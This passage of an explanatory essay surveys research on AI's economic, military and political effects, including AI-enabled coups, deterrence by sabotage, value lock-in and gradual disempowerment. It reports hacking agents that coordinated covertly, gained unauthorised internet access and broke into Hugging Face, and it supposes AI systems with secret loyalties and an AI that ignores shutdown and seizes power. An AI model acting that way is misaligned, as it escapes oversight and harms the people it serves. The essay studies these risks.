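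Effects on output have been small as well. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Japanese outlet @IT (2026) reports that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

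These results fit the slow case, but they are weak evidence against the fast one. Someone who expects sudden change once AI can do whole jobs would also expect little effect before then. The executives answered before the more capable systems of 2026 came out, and their forecasts reflect what firms are planning for rather than what such systems could do.

Change may already be faster for young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed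 groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss in the economy as a whole. Firms appear to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers.

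Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the gap opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. In the first version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they reported a 13 per cent relative decline after allowing for changes at each firm. They now say that such estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only late that year, so something else may have started the decline.

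### How long can workers' losses last?

If AI displaced many workers quickly, the effects could outlast the disruption. The best-studied recent parallel is the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese exports to the United States after 2000. By 2011 it had eliminated a million US manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million US jobs overall, according to MIT's *Q&A* with the economist David Autor.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the places most exposed to Chinese competition still had lower employment and lower income per person in 2019, nearly a decade after the shock levelled off in 2010. The paper compared commuting zones, which are areas within which people live and work. Over the whole period, import competition reduced manufacturing employment by 1.54 per cent of the population studied, which was 55 per cent of the observed decline. Jobs outside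 manufacturing offset little of this, as 86 per cent of the net loss in manufacturing jobs showed up as lower employment overall.

Imports also made goods cheaper, but not enough to compensate everyone. Autor and colleagues conclude that, even on generous estimates of this benefit, average real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones. They found similar effects, though not of the same size, where coal mining had declined since the 1980s, so lasting local damage is not unique to trade with China.

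The comparison with AI is closest for towns that depend on one kind of work, such as call centres. If AI replaced that work within a few years, shops and other local businesses would lose customers while the displaced workers were looking for jobs. But the young workers in the Stanford study are spread across many occupations and probably many places, and people starting their careers can usually move or retrain more easily than middle-aged factory workers. These young workers are also missing out on new jobs rather than losing ones they already have, and nobody yet knows how long that will affect their careers.

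AI could also do more damage than Chinese imports did. Imports competed mainly with manufacturing, which left most other work for people to move into, and the pressure stopped growing after about ten years. AI might keep spreading to the jobs that displaced workers move to. But if it increased total output greatly, governments would have more to spend on helping those workers.

Losses that last for decades may still be reversible. In an interview about the China study, Hanson suggested larger unemployment payments, local training and help for remaining employers in areas hit by shocks. These measures could limit the damage, but they would not give people back the years they had already spent out of work.

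### Could one country outgrow the rest?

At very high growth rates, a short delay produces a large gap between countries. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one a year behind the other. If both grow by 3 per cent a year, the leader is 3 per cent larger. If output doubles every year, the leader is twice as large. If output doubles every month, the leader is twelve doublings ahead, which makes it about 4,000 times as large. The gap shrinks if growth slows, and once both economies have returned to 3 per cent growth, the leader is again only 3 per cent larger.

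Davidson considers a more lasting divergence in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He begins with countries that neither trade nor share technology, and whose growth speeds up as they get larger:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another, and they initially grow at 4 and 2 per cent a year. After 20 years the larger economy is six times as large as the smaller, and after 24 years it is 26 times as large. The smaller economy follows the same path 25 years later. As in the equation for software progress, output eventually becomes infinite, in year 25 for the larger economy, so the equation holds only until physical limits slow growth.

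Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that share, and Davidson thinks the United States might reach it on its own by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

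No country makes everything it needs, either. Chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which other countries would have to learn to build if they stopped trading. Davidson imagines that an abrupt end to trade might cut a country's output to a third of its previous level for a while. A government might accept this if its economy could double within weeks, but at growth rates close to today's, the recovery would take decades.

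Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A country that is behind can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. Rivals can hack the leading country's computers, train their models on the outputs of its AI systems, or buy one of its robots and take it apart. The leading country's companies would also have strong reasons to sell AI services abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. If American AI helped German factories build robots, Germany would have the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them. A ban on these sales would cost the companies revenue and might give the business to Chinese competitors.

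A commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks this objection will weaken once AI does the research, because there would be no human researchers to leak secrets or work as spies, and AI systems deep into an intelligence explosion could defend themselves better against hackers. That might protect new software, but a foreign buyer could still study a robot.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most plausible version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Some allies might hesitate, because others among them could later use the same approach to outgrow them. He thinks a single company could possibly outgrow the world, but that this is unlikely.

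Even a country that succeeded would not automatically stay ahead. Its growth would slow as technology approached its limits, and other countries would catch up. Davidson thinks it could still stay dominant by taking resources that others could not get back. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead could keep its dominance after rivals matched its technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources, or whether other countries would stop it.

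## How could a lead in AI turn into military or political dominance?

To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would need many doublings of output and tight control over its technology. A lead in AI might bring dominance sooner if a state used it to disarm or coerce its rivals, or if a small group used it to take over their own country. Both depend on how large the lead becomes.

### How four months can become forty

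Suppose one AI project is four months ahead of its closest rival when it automates its research and starts to advance ten times as fast. The rival continues at today's pace. Over the next four months, the leader makes forty months of progress at today's pace and the rival makes four, so the gap grows from four months of progress to forty. The rival has now reached the level at which the leader sped up. If the rival speeds up in the same way, the gap stops growing, but it doesn't shrink until the leader slows down.

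The gap grows only because the follower speeds up later. If both projects speed up on the same day, perhaps because they use the same tools, the leader stays ahead by the amount of progress that takes four months at today's pace, which the follower could then cover in 12 days.

The lead can also grow when the acceleration is gradual. On the 17-month path described earlier, a follower four months behind would end up more than four doublings behind, with software roughly a twentieth as good. At today's pace, four months is slightly less than one doubling. If the returns to research effort are below 1, progress slows and a four-month lag leaves the follower fewer and fewer doublings behind. Four months is a realistic starting figure, since Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about that much.

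### From better software to military power

Jim Mitre of the think tank RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). How much military power better software would bring is a separate question. Mitre and Joel Predd had listed five problems that AGI could cause, two of which concern dominance. A "wonder weapon" might suddenly appear and give its first owner a large advantage, or AI might shift the balance of power more broadly. The other three are that non-experts could make weapons of mass destruction, that AI systems could themselves threaten security, and that relations between states could become less stable.

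In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the first two are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. His objections apply to some routes to dominance more than others.

Cyber operations are probably the fastest route, because they need no new factories. Mitre's million programmers could search a rival's software for flaws and attack its power grid, communications and military supply systems at once. AI systems have already carried out a large attack without anyone asking them to. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging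 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An army may be better defended than Hugging Face, however, and a defender can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws. Chan and colleagues think that both threats and defences in cyberspace could move at the speed of AI, although organisations may be slow to install the repairs. A large lead would still matter, because a defender whose AI is far behind would miss more of the flaws. But that defender can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and rebuild much of what it loses. A cyberattack also can't occupy territory, so it would be most dangerous as preparation for another kind of attack.

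AI could also speed up weapons development, but this route to dominance is slower. AI might invent a much better way to control a swarm of drones, but the state would still have to build the drones and teach its armed forces to use them. Fearon stresses that each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different knowledge and goals. A more capable AI can't remove all of the conflicts between them. The state could let the AI make many of the decisions, but it would then have to trust an untested system with its weapons.

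A state could also try to win through mass production. As with economic growth, the value of a lead depends on how quickly production doubles. If both sides' robot industries double every year, a four-month lead makes the leader's industry only 26 per cent larger than its rival's. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as large. Monthly doublings are speculative, and large new factories would be easy for a rival to see and bomb.

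### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Even a large advantage in drones and hackers doesn't make it safe to invade a state that can destroy the invader's cities. Nuclear weapons protect weak states as well as strong ones. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power had promised to defend it. Now its arsenal makes an invasion very dangerous, and the far larger American arsenal has not enabled the United States to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

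To avoid nuclear retaliation, a leading state would need to destroy or disable almost every enemy weapon before the enemy could fire. AI might help it track missile launchers and submarines, break into command systems or intercept the missiles that survived. But if the enemy has 100 warheads in separate places and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it would still fail about one time in ten. The attacker also couldn't know the true figures, because it can't rehearse the attack against an opponent who is trying to make it fail.

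The defender has many ways to do this, including some that don't require advanced AI. Fearon suggests decoys, random weapon placement, and command systems isolated from outside networks. If missile defence became very good, a state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among that country's most serious problems.

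Fearon's argument against a quick conquest of a nuclear power is convincing, but it is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and most of the others would have to rely on an ally's promise of protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", in which rivals' nuclear forces no longer restrain the leader, from "subnuclear dominance", or superiority in every kind of conflict below that level. Given Fearon's objections, the first is much less likely than the second. A state with subnuclear dominance could not safely invade Russia or China, but it might win most smaller disputes.

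Rivals can also shrink a lead by stealing the software. The weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that a company could protect its models against a superpower determined to steal them. If they are right, a single theft could erase months of the leader's lead, though the leader would keep any advantage in chips. Past leads have also eroded through imitation. But if AI progress became ten times faster, a stolen model would fall as far behind in about five weeks as it would in a year at today's pace.

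### How the expectation of dominance can cause war

A lead can be dangerous even if it never produces dominance, because a rival may attack to stop it from growing. Political scientists explain this with the commitment problem, which arises when a state would benefit from promising not to use its future strength but can't make anyone believe the promise. Fearon described it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed a more general account in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

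In a simple example, two states dispute a prize, such as control of a region, that is worth 1 in each period. Both value the next period at 0.9 times the present one, so owning the prize forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. They can divide it peacefully or fight a war whose winner keeps all of it permanently. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.15 per period, whoever wins. One state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now, but its chance will fall to 10 per cent in the next period and stay there.

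If the declining state fights now, it can expect (0.5 − 0.15) × 10 = 3.5. If it waits, a war in the next period would be worth (0.1 − 0.15) × 10 = −0.5, which is worse than having nothing. The rising state knows this and can then take the whole prize without a fight. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, even if the rising state offers it everything in the first period, so the declining state does better by attacking now.

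Both sides would prefer a deal to war. For example, if the declining state received 40 per cent of the prize forever, the deal would be worth 4 to it and 6 to the rising state, while a war now would give each only 3.5. But once the rising state is stronger, it has no reason to keep giving up that share, and no court can force it to.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 4 percentage points per period, so that it takes ten periods to go from 50 to 10 per cent. After one period, fighting would still be worth 3.1 to the declining state, so the rising state can't yet take everything. The rising state can keep the peace by giving up 71 per cent of the prize in the first period, because 0.71 + 0.9 × 3.1 = 3.5, and it can make similar bargains in each later period. A sudden shift leaves no time for such bargains, so even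 people who doubt that AI will bring lasting dominance have a reason to worry about an intelligence explosion.

A higher cost of war, by contrast, makes fighting less attractive. If the cost were 0.4 per period instead of 0.15, fighting now would be worth only 1, no more than the best possible peace. A nuclear war would cost much more than that, so the example gives two nuclear powers little reason to start one deliberately. Limited attacks, such as sabotaging a data centre, are more tempting because their cost seems low, but the other side may retaliate and the conflict may grow beyond what either wanted.

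The declining state also has to believe that the shift is coming, and it can be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. A government that fears a disarming strike may attack first even if such a strike is technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a mild form of this in a RAND crisis exercise. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. The exercise can't be used to predict what a president would do, but it suggests that beliefs about first-mover advantage affect decisions before anyone has tested those beliefs.

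Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps expects the most dangerous period to be a long one before AGI, when neither side knows how close the other is. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. The commitment problem supports Brundage on speed, since a slow shift in power leaves more room for bargains, but it doesn't weaken Kreps's case for openness. Speed and openness may also be hard to combine, because a state racing to win has good reasons to hide its progress.

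### Can a leading state bind itself?

The most direct solution would be a promise that the leader can't break later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might make one. The country could build its AI systems with fixed limits, such as being unable to operate outside a certain area. A ban on first strikes would be harder to build in, because a machine can check its location much more easily than it can judge whether an order amounts to a first strike. Each side would also have an incentive to propose tests it secretly knew how to cheat.

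A more speculative idea is to make valuable assets, such as weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure, degrade automatically if there is credible evidence that the United States has broken its promise. The United States could avoid this by training a new AI system without the mechanism. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that detection of such a system could also trigger the degradation, but a software project inside an existing data centre may be very hard to detect from outside.

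Ordinary arms control has the same difficulty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look deep into a country's commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to be distinguishable from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. The proposal could make some weapons easier to count, but it would not reveal how close a company was to automating its own research, which is what a worried rival most wants to know.

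### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, assume that rivals won't trust such promises. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Because each state expects this, none has much to gain from trying.

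The rivals have reason to act because the project could let its owner dominate them if it succeeds, or produce an AI that nobody controls if it fails. They could spy on it, covertly tamper with its training runs, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. To keep this from leading to a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

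MAIM addresses the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power, so nobody needs to trust a promise about what happens afterwards. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to respond after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know how close the rival is. That could be difficult in a software-driven intelligence explosion, because the chips and buildings might look the same as before. The threshold for acting is also vague, because all the leading AI companies are already trying to automate their research, which a state could read as a bid for dominance or as normal business.

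Critics disagree about whether MAIM is too aggressive or too weak. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr describes MAIM as a threat of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead. Others, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that governments would have the foresight to threaten a rival in time.

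*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply published in AI Frontiers, rejects both complaints. It argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war, so stopping it is self-defence. As for foresight, intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, so they probably could sabotage a rival's AI project. But political leaders might not use that ability at the right moment, and the other side might not accept their definition of self-defence.

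*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a more favourable view of deterrence but describes how it could fail. Deterrence would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. If companies made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks, a rival could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security helps keep AI away from thieves and terrorists, but it also removes the milder forms of sabotage on which MAIM relies. The slowdown could still be useful, since both sides would have to slow down, whereas a state that races ahead speeds up its rival as well.

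Past sabotage has had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor from the air in 1981, and the two countries did not go to war over it. But Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme. An AI project would be easier to hide than a reactor and could keep copies of its models in several places, so an attack might delay it less. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons with which they could retaliate, which Iraq did not.

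Some later RAND work looks for ways to make falling behind in AI less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the Cold War, when each side helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry by making its forces able to survive a first strike. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they coped better with accidents and misuse. In the worked example, these measures would keep the declining state's chances from falling so far, and so reduce its reason to attack. A state can also adopt them without its rival's agreement. However, Jackson's argument assumes that the winner of the sprint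 leaves the others free to keep competing.

### Taking power inside a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a lead in AI could also upset the balance of power within a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. During the Moscow coup attempt of August 1991, for instance, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems and robots did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need that cooperation.

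The group could be the leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officers. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI might help them. The first is open loyalty. A president could commission AI systems that obey only the president and use them to replace officials who object. The second is secret loyalty. People inside an AI company could train a system to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If this system then helped build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on to them, and a government that bought those systems for its army would be giving the plotters military power. The third is exclusive access. A group that alone controlled the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, hack into opponents' systems or persuade key people to cooperate.

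Some of these routes need more physical equipment than others. A takeover by robot soldiers is impossible until armed forces have large numbers of them, and military procurement is slow. AI could persuade people and replace office staff much earlier. A leader already in office would have the easiest task, because they could remove checks on power gradually and perhaps legally. Chan and colleagues argue that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

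Critics can object that no group gains much from its own AI if courts, opposition parties and rival companies all use systems of similar quality. This objection is strong while leads are short and models are widely available. It is much weaker during an intelligence explosion, when a company's internal systems could be far ahead of anything it has released. A government would make the problem worse if it merged all its country's AI companies into one secret project to protect them from foreign spies.

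Another objection is that the plotters might lose control of their AI. To carry out a coup, they would have to give it power over weapons and communications while shutting out most of the people who could supervise it. If it had aims of its own, it could then take power for itself. This risk might deter cautious plotters, which makes a deliberate coup somewhat less likely. But it would not deter reckless ones, and an AI takeover could be at least as bad for everyone else as a coup, so the situation is no safer overall.

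Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, that independent experts should check them for secret loyalties, and that several branches of government should have access to the most capable systems. Refusal is hard to design for an army, which depends on soldiers following lawful orders quickly even when the law is in dispute. It also does little good if the people who want a coup can retrain the system, so the checks would have to cover whoever controls the training. Shared access carries some risk of leaks, but it is relatively easy to arrange while no branch of government depends on AI yet and nobody knows who would benefit from exclusive access.

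## What could make the outcome of an AI transition permanent?

A group that seizes power with the help of AI could lose it within a few years, as many rulers have. Whether an outcome lasts depends on what stops people from reversing it. Those who would want to reverse it may be dead or no longer in control. They may be unable to take back something that has already spread, or to manage without a system they want to remove. Or the people who benefit from the outcome may be strong enough to defend it.

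### What stops people from undoing a change

Extinction is the most final outcome, because nobody would be left to reverse it. But another civilisation might eventually replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle here. If these guesses are right, the chance that nobody ever replaces us is at most about one in four. Preventing extinction would then affect the distant future mostly by changing who lives here, though extinction would be no less bad for the people who died.

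People could also survive but lose control to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this loss permanent if people no longer have meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Suppose an AI that runs a country's army and power grid ignores an order to shut down. If it needs human engineers to repair its machines, the engineers may regain control by refusing to work. They probably couldn't do this if robots handled the repairs.

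Knowledge and model weights are hard to take back because they are easy to copy. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, and about a week later somebody posted them online. No company or court can find every copy of such a file. The harm may still fade as defences improve and the model becomes obsolete. Governments can also control the materials and equipment people need to use the knowledge. Nobody can make physicists forget how an atomic bomb works, but enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can look for. A dangerous AI model would be harder to control in this way, because ordinary data centres can run it.

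Dependence is usually easier to reverse, but reversing it takes time and money. Pilots who leave most of the flying to an autopilot lose some of their skill, so the US aviation regulator recommends that they fly manually more often. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses this as a precedent for AI. In its mathematical model, human skill collapses once AI performance passes a critical level, and removing the AI is not enough to restore it. A perfectly reliable AI does the most long-term damage in the model because it never gives people a reason to practise. The evidence supports the paper's rates of skill loss, but nobody has tested whether the critical level exists, which the paper calls a hypothesis.

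Cost can prolong dependence on AI even when recovery is possible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, suggests that a government that had lost its human experts might see no point in training new ones, because the same money would buy more from AI. Data centres and their supply chains are also expensive and long-lasting, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out, which adds to the problem. A country could still retrain its officials over ten or twenty years if it kept some people who could teach them.

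An outcome can also last because the people in power actively prevent change. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 through surveillance, purges and control of the army. Fortune (2026) reports a count of 92 autocracies worldwide, many of them becoming more repressive. Such a regime can fall if enough soldiers and officials stop obeying, but it might become permanent if AI replaced those people.

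### How AI could preserve a government's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-In*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, makes the fullest argument that the outcome of an AI transition could be permanent. MacAskill's essay summarises it with the example of a government that already dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever.

Human governments find this difficult because nobody can preserve the founders' intentions exactly. Judges have to interpret an old text, and when they die, people with other views replace them. An AI's goals, however, are stored in its weights, which a computer can copy without error. The government would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it. This assumes that people have learned how to give an AI the goals they intend.

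Next, the government would put the AGI in a position to enforce the constitution. Military and police robots would obey the constitution, settle unclear cases by asking the AGI, and stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties.

The government would also keep copies of the weights in many places. If each of ten sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction in a given year, and the government replaced every lost copy, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 10^20. This calculation covers fires and floods, but not a mistake that every copy shares.

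An AI that keeps learning may drift from its original goals. To prevent this, the government could reload the original AGI from time to time and ask it whether the newer systems still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to letting the US Supreme Court call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Finally, the government would have to deal with the events that usually end regimes. AI surveillance could detect a rebellion early, and better forecasts could help the government survive natural disasters and avoid its own mistakes. New inventions would upset the political order less often as fewer remained to be discovered. The government would have no foreign rivals, because the example assumes it already dominates the world.

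Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty without either one dominating. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. That would require a far better understanding of what goes on inside AI systems than anyone has now.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* adds other ways today's choices could last. Leaders might stop ageing, or train AI systems to imitate them closely. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A government could also design its future citizens, most of whom might be digital, to approve of it, so that it would need no secret police. People might make their own beliefs permanent, for example to prove their loyalty to a party or religion. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

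Based on these arguments rather than a calculation from data, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either very good or very bad, with equal chances. An event that shifted the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction, would reduce the variance by a third. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain. He expects more than half of the reduction to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

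### How a short rule could become a long one

A ruler could stay in power forever without knowing how at the start, by using each period of secure rule to arrange a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can probably hold on for ten years, and they use those years to secure the next 20, and the 20 to secure the next 40. The first period of security might come from measures with a good purpose, such as widespread surveillance to protect people from new biological weapons.

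For example, a ruler with fixed ten-year terms might have a 10 per cent risk of losing power in the first term and halve that risk in each later term. The chance of never losing power is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent, the ruler has only a 12 per cent chance of staying in power for 20 terms and is certain to lose it eventually.

The risk also has to fall fast enough for the ruler to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. Suppose the risk in each term is 10 per cent divided by the term's number, so it is 10 per cent in the first term, 5 per cent in the second and about 3.3 per cent in the third. The ruler then has a 69 per cent chance of lasting 20 terms and a 47 per cent chance of lasting 1,000, but the chance still approaches zero as the number of terms grows. If some danger that the ruler can't remove adds a constant risk of even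 1 per cent per term, the chance of survival drops below half within 700 years.

However, the terms in MacAskill's version get longer. If each term lasts twice as long as the one before, 20 terms add up to more than ten million years, and a constant risk of 10 per cent per term leaves a ruler a 12 per cent chance of lasting that long. The dispute is over whether any real ruler could keep extending their security like this.

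### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control permanently without anyone seizing it and without a sudden jump in AI capability. Its starting point is that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to workers. Companies have to sell things people want, and a government that relies on taxes needs citizens healthy and educated enough to work. It also needs soldiers and police officers willing to obey.

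If AI did most of the work, these reasons to look after people would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they can afford to ignore most citizens while they buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could do the same, and with AI police it would need the loyalty of even fewer people.

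Competition would make the change hard to resist. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and governments would face similar pressure from other countries. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, making those jobs easier to automate.

Remedies could move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, people would come to depend on the state for their living just as it stopped needing their taxes.

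The loss might not look like a disaster at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call the process "effectively irreversible". Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies would no longer work, so people would have lost the means to regain their influence.

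Values could settle in a similar way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a cycle in which institutions influence users, users influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. In the model, a population can converge on values that suit most or all of its groups badly, without anyone planning it. So far there is little evidence of anything similar in real societies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how everyday use of language models can disempower people, but describes the process in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and structural.

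In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path may branch or reverse. History gives him some support. Industrial workers were poor and in many countries couldn't vote, but they won shorter hours and political rights. They had leverage, though, because factories couldn't run without them. Similar resistance could work against AI while employers and governments still rely on human labour, but it would be much weaker afterwards.

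### Would a permanent regime decay?

Even some supporters of the lock-in argument think it is underdeveloped. Holden Karnofsky claimed that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

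The economist Robin Hanson rejects the claim that immortality leads to stable values. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, he explains that software decays even though it doesn't age. Programmers keep adapting a program to new hardware and new customers, and each change ties together parts that used to be separate. Later changes become harder, until the owners give up and write a new program. Legal systems also become more tangled and rigid with age.

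A government that kept its original AGI for comparison would have some protection against this. But the original would become outdated, as old software does. Suppose it had to decide how many votes a digital person should get after making a thousand copies of itself. If the constitution's drafters never considered this, someone would have to teach the AGI about digital people, and that teaching might affect its decision. If the decision were wrong, every copy of the AGI would make the same mistake. The regime might then fail, or it might last for a very long time, enforcing something its founders never wanted.

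Distance would also make it hard to preserve one set of values. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a central government couldn't correct a distant colony in time. It could send a copy of the original AGI with the settlers, but nobody at home could enforce that copy's decisions. The colonies' values might diverge. That would prevent a single permanent constitution, though it wouldn't undo the original division of territory.

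Past regimes have lasted far less time than the argument requires. According to Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then. The second figure must include many regimes that began before 2000, because those founded later have hardly had time to reach it. If dictatorships lasted 25 years on average and their risk of falling were constant, each would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting a century.

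There is also little sign that the risk keeps falling as institutions get older, which is what the 81 per cent example assumes:

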